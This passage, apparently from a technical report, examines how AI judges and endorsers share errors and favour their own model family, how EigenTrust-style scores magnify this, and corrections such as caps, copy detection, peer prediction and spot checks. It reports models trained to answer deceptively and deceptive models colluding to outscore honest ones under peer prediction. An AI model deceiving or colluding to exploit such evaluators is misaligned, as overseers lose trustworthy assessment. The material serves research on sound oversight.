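The 60 percent figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. It doesn't measure how often they err together, so it isn't an error correlation of 0.6. It still matters to an editor, because two reviewers who make different mistakes about a flash point will at least disagree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and more tempting than others. Two people who had never met might also agree on a tempting wrong answer more than a third of the time.

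In a regression on the Helm data, a shared developer raised the match rate by 2.2 percentage points, less than one might expect. Accuracy had a larger effect, with the predicted match rate rising by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, where the researchers knew more about how the models were built, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture another 7.6.

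Sorting agents by developer can also make two of them look independent when they tend to make the same mistakes. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

The study also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions. The newest were Llama 3.3, Mistral Large, Amazon's Nova Pro, GPT-4o mini and a Claude Sonnet from October 2024. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of these applicants were surely unsuitable, but the result suggests that shared judgement can also exclude good work. If one model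 wrongly rejects a chapter, the next five may reject it too.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so a measure of similarity has to correct for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

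Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3 percent (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so they would agree on 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

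Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The trend complicates any scheme that selects endorsers by score. An editor who replaces weak reviewers with strong ones gets fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors are more likely to be ones the reviewers share. The replacement can still be worthwhile. In Kim and colleagues' job market, firms did best when they used the latest model from each developer, even though those models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones.

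### Judges that mark by their own errors

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the other models. Such a judge gives credit for a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 5 that the judge gets wrong, so both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 15, the judge marks 64 of the weaker model's answers correct: the 55 that both got right and 9 shared mistakes. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong. At that rate the weaker model would score nearly 70, almost ten points too high.

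The same rule underrates a stronger model. If the model gets 90 questions right, including 15 that the judge gets wrong, the judge credits it with 75 right answers and perhaps 3 shared wrong ones, or 78 in all. On the real Helm data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. In the handbook, E could write the best account of a technical standard, and A and B would still mark it down at the points where it avoids their mistake.

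Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test of judges. They asked 39 models 8,707 questions in science, law and other subjects, once with answer options and once without. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. The judges were three sizes of Qwen2.5, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, Llama 3.3 and Ministral 8B. The researchers measured similarity using the multiple-choice version of the questions.

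Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because weak models resemble a good judge less and also deserve lower marks. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, which is still substantial. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did clearly better on the multiple-choice version (51 versus 41 percent).

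The study shows an association, and Goel and colleagues say proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it worse. But shared error is a natural explanation, since similarity was measured on the same questions the judges had to mark. The effect also appeared with similar models from other families, so using a judge from a different developer doesn't necessarily avoid it.

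### Why a judge's favourite may deserve to win

Family preference is harder to measure than it looks. If a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers, they may simply be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, worked out how to separate these explanations. They used four open-weight families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families to 194 open-ended prompts, in both orders:

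194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgements

No judge saw its own answers. An answer earned 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. If a judge's verdict changed when the order of the answers changed, both answers got 0.5.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 percent of the available credit and the other families' answers an average of 46.0 percent. This gap of 16 points overstates the bias, because the other three judges also rated Qwen's answers well, giving them 54.4 percent. Comparing judges on the same candidate removes the effect of the candidate's quality and leaves a lift of 7.6 points.

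| Family | Credit from its own judge | Average credit from the other judges | Lift | Gap between the judge's own family and its other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The Yi judge favored its relative, although the gap in the last column doesn't show it. The judge gave its relative about as much credit as it gave the others, but Yi's answers were the weakest of the four and the other judges gave them far less. Across the families, the gap mostly measured how good a family's answers were (correlation 0.95). The lift did not follow quality, and it was positive for all four families.

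So in the handbook case, H can't detect A's family preference from A's high ratings of B and D alone. H would need C to review the same chapters, and C hasn't. A's two endorsements at 0.9 are compatible with a large preference, no preference, or A being too hard on its relatives.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether familiarity could explain the family effect. Language models assign probabilities to text, and a judge assigned each word or word fragment in its own family's answers about twice the probability, on average, of those in other families' answers. When the researchers added this measure to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61 percent. Familiarity may explain that reduction, or something else may make the text both easier to predict and more appealing.

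They also collected verdicts from people on a sample of the answers. Controlling for these verdicts left the family effect almost unchanged, which is further evidence that better answers don't explain it. This doesn't rule out shared error, since a Qwen judge might prefer a Qwen answer because it rates a false statement in it as true. The people agreed on only two thirds of the items.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the judges changed their verdict with the order of the answers in 55 percent of cases. Each of these cases was counted as a tie, which may have hidden a preference. Among the stable verdicts, the average lift was 21 points instead of 6.7, but these verdicts came disproportionately from certain judges, so Awuni and colleagues don't treat 21 points as a corrected estimate. They did not test code, mathematics or closed models.

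### Families that show no favour

Other studies had less consistent results. *Play Favorites* (2025) corrects for quality and reports that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges compared feedback on stories. Relative to the other judges, a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but a Qwen judge marked its family down by 2.8.

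Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, found that DeepSeek v3.2 did not favor models from its own family. They compared its scores with those of Gemini 3 Flash on the same work, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek v3.2 scored every model higher than Gemini 3 Flash did: DeepSeek R1 by 0.128, QwQ 32B by 0.122 and Llama 3.1 8B by 0.114. DeepSeek R1 therefore gained at most 0.014 more than the models from other families.

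A test with newer models is harder to interpret. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks, and reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. On one measure, though, each judge scored its own family's agent higher than the other judge did. The GPT-5.4 agent got 0.73 from GPT-5.4 and 0.67 from Gemini, and the Gemini agent got 0.90 from Gemini and 0.85 from GPT-5.4. These gaps are about as large as the lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured. On the other measure, Gemini gave both agents higher scores than GPT-5.4 did, and the difference was larger for the GPT-5.4 agent.

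EigenBench, which applies EigenTrust to models' judgements, offers a test closer to a web of trust. Chang and colleagues checked how the scores changed when another model joined the group. A 400-point difference in score means ten times as much trust. When Claude 3.5 Haiku joined a group that included Claude 4 Sonnet, Sonnet's score rose from 1530 to 1543. Haiku scored 1427 in a group without Sonnet and 1420 in a group with it.

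If the two Claude models favoured each other, both should have gained. The gain of 13 points isn't much evidence either, because GPT 4.1, which had no related model in the group, rose by 10 when Haiku joined. But the test could hardly have detected a modest preference. If one judge in six gives a model 6.7 points more support, the model's average support rises by only about one point, which would probably move its score by less than ten points.

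These results suggest that family preference is real in some models, amounts to a few percentage points in most tests that find it, and can be absent or even reversed. H shouldn't assume that A favours D just because they share a developer, or rule it out because a study of another model found no such preference.

### Different developers, same errors

Correlated errors seem to be the harder problem to fix, because they persist between models from different developers. The evidence from current models comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which compared ordinary language models with "decision models". Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. All the judges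 rated the same essays, dialogues and answers against the same written criteria, and the study compared their ratings with people's.

A decision model can make the same mistakes as language models, even though it works very differently. The researchers took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident in each of seven rating tasks, 84 in all, and checked how three language models had judged the same items. Of their 252 verdicts, 96.0 percent repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the share was 86.5 percent, compared with an expected 47.9 percent.

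The expected figures are high because Rao and Callison-Burch calculated them from how often each language model gave the same wrong rating on other items with the same criterion and human rating. A general habit of marking harshly therefore doesn't explain the difference. More expensive models from the same three developers (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's confident errors and 79.8 percent of the Decider's.

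Some of these "errors" may be defensible. Where several people had rated an item, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, and the judges may all have followed a convention that the raters didn't share. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about plain matters of fact, such as a flash point, but it is still quite strong evidence that agreement among vendors doesn't show agreement with people.

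The Decider also shows how two vendors' models can share errors. Perplexity built it on Qwen3.8, a model from Alibaba, and its published training code uses a GPT-5.6 model to label some artificial examples. The handbook's table would list an agent running on the Decider under a single developer, although three companies' models went into it. Even when nobody copies anything, models may learn from the same web pages. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement alone can't show whether models reasoned independently, saw the same test material or inherited something from a common training process.

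### How many endorsers are there really?

When H averages several ratings, independent errors tend to cancel out and shared ones don't. If n endorsers are equally accurate and every pair has error correlation r, the average is as precise as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent endorsers. Ten endorsers with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more hardly helps, since a hundred would be worth 1.66 and no number could exceed 1/r, or 1.67.

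*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.2, independent ones.

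The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8 percent. The best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two similar datasets, though identifying that judge required knowing the answers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

The most worrying figure for H is the error rate of unanimous verdicts. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. An editor who saw nine endorsements from seven developers and no objection would probably stop checking.

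Some of the judges' errors may not be real mistakes, because the sentence pairs were often ambiguous and a judge that sided with 45 people against 55 was counted as wrong. But ambiguity can't fully explain the result, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed. In a different test, where judges chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance, they were equivalent to 2.0.

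A shared developer again made little difference in the main test. The errors of the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, as did those of the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 independent judges, less than the original nine had been worth, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

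*SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for products in online shops, found a clearer family effect. Its 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Some of them differed only in their instructions, which may explain why errors within a family were so much more correlated than in Kohli's panel. The handbook's agents A, B and D could also differ only in their instructions if X sells only one suitable model.

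There is also some evidence that models from the same family are worse at catching each other's mistakes. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered factual questions that came with a misleading cue, such as a false appeal to authority. When a second model from the same family checked the answers, accuracy on the authority cue rose from 66.5 to 74.0 percent. GPT-4o was a better checker than the same-family model on three of the four kinds of cue.

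*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) emphasises that the number of effective endorsers depends on the question they have to answer, so H can't take 2.2 from a test on sentence pairs and apply it to chapters on solvents. The formula also describes only averages, so it doesn't give the chance that ten reviewers all miss the same mistake. That chance depends on whether their errors cluster on a few passages or spread over many.

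### A family that endorses only itself

Shared errors and family preference affect individual ratings, and EigenTrust can magnify their effect when it passes those ratings around the graph. In the handbook, the agents from developer X (A, B and D) together hold 0.349 of all trust. A and B endorse only agents from X, and D has endorsed nobody. Suppose D reviews A's and B's chapters, honestly finds both good, and endorses them equally. The only trust that then leaves the family is the fixed 20 percent that everyone returns to H in each round.

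The family's total then follows from a short calculation. In each round it keeps 80 percent of its own trust and receives 80 percent of what H passes to A:

family total = 0.8 × (family total) + 0.8 × 0.529 × (H's score)

Solving this gives a family total of 4 × 0.529 × (H's score). H's score is now 0.263, so the family holds 0.558 of all trust. How the members divide their endorsements among themselves doesn't affect the result, so this total and E's drop to 0.079 are the same as in the earlier example where D endorsed only B. C and E together hold 0.179, less than a third of the family's share, even though H's trust in C is nearly as high as H's trust in A.

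Other choices by D show how much of this comes from preference.

| D's endorsements | Total for developer X's agents | E's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.349 | 0.117 |
| A, B, C and E equally | 0.392 | 0.145 |
| The same, with 7 percent of D's trust moved from C and E to A and B | 0.409 | 0.139 |
| Only A and B, equally | 0.558 | 0.079 |

A preference of 7 points, roughly what Awuni and colleagues measured (though in a different unit), has little effect if D spreads its endorsements widely. But if D reviews only its relatives, the effect is large even when D has no preference. The editor can accidentally cause D to review only relatives when assigning reviews.

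A small preference for work from an agent's own model family can have a larger effect where endorsements are scarce. If each agent endorses only the best chapter it has read, a few extra points decide which of several closely rated chapters it endorses, and trust may stay within the family even though no agent is strongly biased.

Concentrating trust is dangerous when the trusted agents share errors. Suppose A, B and D all believe that the flash point is 31 °C, C and E know that it is 13 °C, and H settles the question with a vote weighted by the agents' scores. The wrong figure wins with 57 percent of the vote before D's endorsements and 76 percent after them, so the mistake looks better supported to H.

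## Correcting scores for shared developers and training data

Most proposed corrections for family preference and shared errors change how much each endorsement counts. Others change what reviewers see or replace some endorsements with outside evidence.

### Dropping or merging a family's endorsements

The simplest correction is to ignore every endorsement between agents from the same developer. Margalit and colleagues similarly left the marks each model gave itself out of their ranking, but each of their twelve models still had eleven other judges. In the handbook, the rule would remove A's endorsements of B and D and B's endorsement of D, leaving B and D with no endorsements.

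D's chapter may be excellent, but H would have no score for it. EigenTrust would give D zero, the same as an agent whose work H had found to be bad, and E would rise from 0.117 to 0.143 without any new evidence. Newcomers from large developers would often have this problem, since many of the available reviewers would be their relatives. The rule also discards criticism, although a relative's complaint is probably better evidence than its praise. If A tends to favour D's work and still finds a fault in it, H should take the fault seriously.

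H could instead count all of X's agents as one endorser, which gives D a score of 0.81. The table compares this with the other treatments, using the earlier probability calculation. The figures only illustrate the arithmetic and don't come from a tested system.

| Treatment of endorsements within X | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Count A and B as independent | 0.883 | 0.56 |
| Assume an error correlation of 0.6 | 0.839 | 0.56 |
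| Count A and B as one endorser | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Drop them all | no score | 0.56 |

Merging the endorsers assumes that A and B always make the same mistakes, which discounts their endorsements too much if one sometimes catches what the other misses. H also needs a rule for disagreements. If A rates D at 0.9 and B rates it at 0.4, an average hides that B may have found a serious fault.

A cap is less drastic. H could limit the combined influence of one developer's agents, much as Advogato limited how much trust could flow through one account. X's agents held 76 percent of the vote on the flash point after D had endorsed its relatives. With a 40 percent cap per developer, the correct figure would win by 60 to 40. But X's agents would also lose under that cap if their figure were the correct one. MiniRep has a similar cap, but its tests did not isolate the cap's effect.

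### Judges from several developers

H can also change who reviews whom. Suppose C reviews D's chapter and endorses it at 0.7. Even if H counts X's agents as one endorser, D's score rises from 0.81 to 1 − 0.19 × 0.44 = 0.916, as long as C's errors are independent of A's. This increase is larger than B's endorsement could add under any treatment in the table.

A panel with one judge from each developer also reduces the effect of family preference, because every candidate shares a family with one judge. The preferences cancel only roughly, since some judges favour their own family more than others do. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. The outcome differed in 18.5 percent of comparisons. Family preference probably doesn't explain all of this difference, since removing one family from the balanced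 panel also changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes. They recommend reporting how such a panel's results change with its composition.

Choosing seeds and judges from several developers is less effective against shared errors. In Kohli's panel of nine models, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Removing Gemini made the panel's majority vote 1.3 percentage points more accurate, and removing any one of five other judges also helped. A judge from another developer can therefore make a panel less accurate if it mostly repeats the panel's existing mistakes.

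Another approach is to infer the groups from how the judges vote, without using developers' names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes "bridging", the method Community Notes uses to choose which notes appear under misleading posts on a social network. A note needs support from users who usually disagree. For the handbook, praise from A and C would count for more if the two often disagreed about other chapters. This could reveal groups that H didn't know about, but it doesn't help when A and C disagree about style and share a mistaken belief about flash points.

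### Weighting endorsers by the errors they share

If H knew how often each pair of endorsers made the same mistakes, it could give less weight to endorsers that mostly repeat others. To measure this, H needs passages for which it knows the right answer. Suppose A and B each misjudge 5 of 50 such passages. They will share about 0.5 errors on average if they err independently, and about three if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. H could detect strong dependence this way but not measure it precisely, because one more shared error would change the estimated correlation by 0.22. Kohli found that estimates of a panel's effective size stabilized at about 200 items.

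Even perfect knowledge of the correlations may not help much. Suppose three equally accurate reviewers, A, B and C, review the same chapter. A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.3 with C's. The best weights are about 29 percent each for A and B and 42 percent for C. This makes the three reviews as informative as 1.69 independent reviews, compared with 1.67 for a plain average. Reweighting can stop A and B from dominating the result, but it can't make up for the lack of another independent review.

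Kohli's test results are consistent with this. If the nine judges had erred independently, a majority vote should have been right about 94 percent of the time on the main dataset, but it was right only 72.0 percent of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which required the correct answers, raised this to 72.2 percent. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, scored 70.7 percent, probably because it counted shared errors as evidence of accuracy. On another dataset, the same method closed 10.5 percent of the gap, the best result for any stable method. Weights based on the measured correlations closed 20.6 percent of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another.

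Newer methods model the causes of agreement between judges. *CARE* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the work's true quality on the scores from the effect of hidden factors that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. According to Kohli, an earlier version reduced errors in the combined scores by up to 25 percent. *VoirDire* (2026) points out that most other methods for combining judges' scores leave out such factors. A hidden factor is hard to distinguish from quality when every judge shares it. If all the handbook's reviewers had learned the same wrong flash point, their scores would look the same as if the figure were right.

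### What shared mistakes reveal

Researchers combining databases faced a similar problem before language models existed. Websites copy from each other without saying so, which can make a false value look well supported. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, detect copying by comparing the sources' values. Two good sources will often share true values, since each fact has only one, but they should rarely share a false value unless one copied from the other or both copied from a third.

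Their formula compares how likely the observed values are with and without copying. Suppose each source is wrong 20 percent of the time, each fact has ten possible false values, and a copier copies 80 percent of what it publishes. Then the evidence changes the odds that two sources are dependent as follows:

- each shared true value multiplies the odds by (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.2
- each shared false value multiplies them by (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2 = 40.2
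- each difference multiplies them by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

Suppose H initially estimates a 20 percent chance that A and D are dependent, then compares ten figures from their chapters. If the chapters share eight correct figures and differ on the other two, H's estimate falls to about 4 percent. If the chapters instead give the same wrong values for those two, the estimate rises above 99.9 percent.

The method then discounts each source's vote by the chance that it copied. The quick version calculates a source's vote by multiplying together (1 − c × P) for each source already counted, where c is the share of values a copier copies and P is the probability that the two sources are dependent. In one example from the paper, three sources agree on a value, c is 0.8, and each pair has a 40 percent chance of being dependent. Their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or 2.14 in total, close to the exact answer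 of 2.08.

Suppose, judging from the other figures in the handbook, that there is a 99 percent chance that any two of X's agents are dependent and a 10 percent chance that C and E are. The wrong flash point then gets 1 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 1.25 votes and the correct one gets 1 + 0.92 = 1.92. The correct flash point wins, although more agents support the wrong one.

Detecting dependence between sources requires knowing which values are true, but finding the true values may require knowing which sources are dependent. Dong and colleagues therefore start with a guess and alternate between estimating true values and estimating dependence until the answers stop changing. They tested this on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books, checking 100 of the books against their covers. A plain vote was right for 71 percent of those 100. Weighting the stores by estimated accuracy raised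 this to 79 percent, correcting for copying to 83 percent, and doing both to 87 percent. In one set of simulations with many copiers, weighting by accuracy alone did worse than a plain vote, because widely copied sources looked accurate. A trust score that ignores shared errors could do worse than a plain vote in the same way.

Language models don't fit this method perfectly, because even unrelated ones often give the same wrong answer. If independent agents gave the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both were wrong, a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by only about 7. Dong and colleagues offer an extension that treats common false values as weaker evidence. The alternating calculation can also settle on the wrong answers. In a simulation where independent sources were wrong 90 percent of the time, it gradually came to favor the copied values. Using passages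 that H has checked would make this less likely.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes later methods that detect correlations more general than copying, or use the history of updates. A shared codebase or handbook usually has such a history. If D entered 31 °C on Monday and A used it on Tuesday after opening D's chapter, A may have copied the figure. If each wrote it without seeing the other's text, shared training is a more likely explanation. H can prevent copying by having agents write their answers before they read each other's work, but this doesn't remove the effect of shared training.

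### Hiding who wrote the chapter

Family preference may depend partly on recognisable wording, so H could remove the authors' names and have a program rewrite every chapter in the same style. Small wording changes seem to help in some cases. When a judge compared its own answer with another model's, replacing two words in its own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose that answer when it was wrong.

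A complete rewrite can have the opposite effect. When judges first rewrote the other model's answer in their own words, they chose their own wrong answers more often. One explanation is that once the styles matched, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. Hiding style can therefore make a shared error more influential.

It is also unclear which features a rewrite should remove. Awuni and colleagues linked family preference to how easily a judge can predict a text, but found no such link with overall similarity in style and meaning. The similarity measure could have missed details such as lists or cautious phrasing. H could record how predictable each chapter is to each judge, and treat it as a warning if chapters from the judge's own family are much more predictable than others.

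The program that rewrites D's chapter could also change its meaning, for example by dropping "unless" from a safety rule or replacing 13 °C with the 31 °C it learned in training. A reviewer would then be judging a text that D didn't write. Removing names is easy and safe, but rewriting a technical chapter may introduce more errors than it prevents.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a report by how well it helps to predict other reports, so it needs no answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, the expert, estimates how likely one answer is before and after seeing a second one. If A is the model under evaluation and B is the model whose answer the expert tries to predict, then

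A's score = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose the expert at first gives B's answer a probability of 0.2. If A's answer raises this to 0.8, A scores log 4, or 1.39. A scores zero if its answer makes no difference, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the probability to 0.1. The program repeats this for every pair of models and averages the results.

The idea is that an informative answer helps predict less informed ones. Someone who can solve a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a wrong solution is little help in predicting what an expert will write. If all the models and experts start with the same expectations about how everyone's answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning no model can gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate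 version for models with different expectations, if there are enough of them and they are a representative sample.

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to be truthful again using peer-prediction scores from an expert with 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a judge with 7 billion parameters. Small experts were often better than large ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. They suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem has to rely more on the answer it sees, which increases the difference between a helpful answer and a misleading one.

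The scores' correlation with accuracy across models and topics varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A flash point is a fact to recall, so it may be closer to the subjects where the method did badly. The choice of expert also mattered in a test on single answers, where the scores' correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24.

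Agents that make the same mistake can score as high as agents that agree on the correct answer. Suppose the expert gives 31 °C and 13 °C a probability of 0.3 each before it sees any answer. After seeing one of them, it gives that figure 0.7 and the other 0.1. D's answer of 31 °C then helps to predict A's and B's answers but not C's and E's, and D scores −0.13 on average. E's answer of 13 °C helps to predict only C's, so E scores −0.61. The wrong answer, 31 °C, gets the higher score even though all five agents have honestly reported what they believe. E might score higher by also explaining why other agents might write 31 °C, since this would help the expert to predict the mistake.

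The theorems concern a model that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion open. When at least two of four models were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters, the deceptive ones scored higher. With a smaller expert, honest models did better in some of these cases. The method also worked with models from three families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, so it doesn't simply reward similarity to the majority.

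Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use peer prediction to pay reviewers. They split the tasks into two halves and, for each pair of reviewers, calculate the following for each half:

(both approve × both reject) − (only the first approves × only the second approves)

The payment is the product of the two results. A reviewer that approves everything, like the excellent coder that approves every patch, would earn nothing, because its counts for "both reject" and "only the second approves" are always zero. But suppose each half has ten chapters, and in each half A and B approve the same seven and reject the same three. Each half gives 7 × 3 = 21, so the payment is 441. If A and C both approve six, both reject two and disagree once in each direction, each half gives 6 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 11, so the payment is 121. A earns more when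 paired with its relative B, even if they rejected three sound chapters because of a shared misconception.

Chen and colleagues report that their method, with reviewers built on different base models, improved factual accuracy by more than 10 percent over existing methods. They prove that a reviewer does best by reporting its own judgement, but that judgement may still be wrong.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this limit is general. Their example is students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but its length is obvious at a glance. If all the students grade by length, their grades agree perfectly. A scheme that uses only the grades, without prior information about how good and bad grades are distributed, can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length.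 It therefore can't guarantee that honest, careful grading earns the highest reward.

The students in this argument choose to grade by length. A mistake that AI agents share from training has the same effect on the scores, even though the agents didn't choose what they learned. If H sees only the agents' reports, H can't distinguish agreement about a false flash point from agreement about a true one.

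Gao and colleagues propose a simpler alternative. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random sample of the essays. Students who graded a sampled essay are rewarded for agreeing with the evaluator, and everyone else gets a fixed reward. Gao and colleagues prove that this needs fewer trusted grades than combining spot checks with any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. Students with a fixed reward gain nothing by matching each other, so the spot checks don't have to offset an incentive to do so.

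### Checks from outside the group

H could apply this by scoring A's reviews only on passages that H has checked, and ignoring whether A agrees with B. Program tests, computer-checked proofs and laboratory measurements can provide similar evidence. Their results don't depend on what A and D learned in training, but they cover only what somebody chose to check. If A and D misread a standard in the same way, D's code will pass a test that A writes for it. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but H still has to check that the theorem matches the handbook's claim.

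Cairn, a platform where agents rate tools, data sources and each other, goes part of the way. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe how a rating carries a score between 0 and 1 and a weight for the strength of its evidence. Direct use has a weight of 1, and inspection without use has a weight of 0.5. If N is the sum of the weights, then before any loss through age

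mean = (1 + sum of weight × score) / (2 + N)

confidence = N / (N + 3)

overall score = confidence × mean + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

An unrated agent gets 0.5 with a confidence of zero, so H can see that nobody has evidence about it. If H dropped the endorsements from D's relatives, this result would be fairer to D than EigenTrust's zero. A single rating of zero from direct use lowers the overall score only to 0.458. Evidence loses half its weight every three days, so an agent needs new evidence to maintain its score.

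However, the rater chooses the weight. If D's flash point is false but A uses it in a calculation and nothing goes wrong, A can still report direct use and give D a perfect rating. Cairn also counts ratings from related agents as separate evidence. Ten perfect ratings from direct use give an overall score of 0.82. If the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the ten ratings are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and the same formula gives 0.58.

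In simulations, Cairn's scores closely matched the agents' true accuracy as long as most raters were honest, but failed abruptly as the share of dishonest raters approached half. When agents dealt only with highly rated peers, they also almost stopped detecting liars, because they collected no new evidence about the others.

Chard and colleagues also rated 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by having a Gemma model judge about three comments from each. The ratings were unrelated to the agents' popularity on the site. A Claude model rated 3,306 of the comments again, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with Gemma's. This agreement shows that the ratings don't depend much on which of the two models gives them. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are right, since models from different developers share many errors and no person checked the comments.

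People also share errors, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the tasks where nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. H can use a few human checks to find out whether unanimous approval is reliable. When Kohli's judges all agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If the same were true of the handbook's reviewers, checking 30 randomly chosen passages that they had all approved would have a 94 percent chance of revealing at least one mistake.

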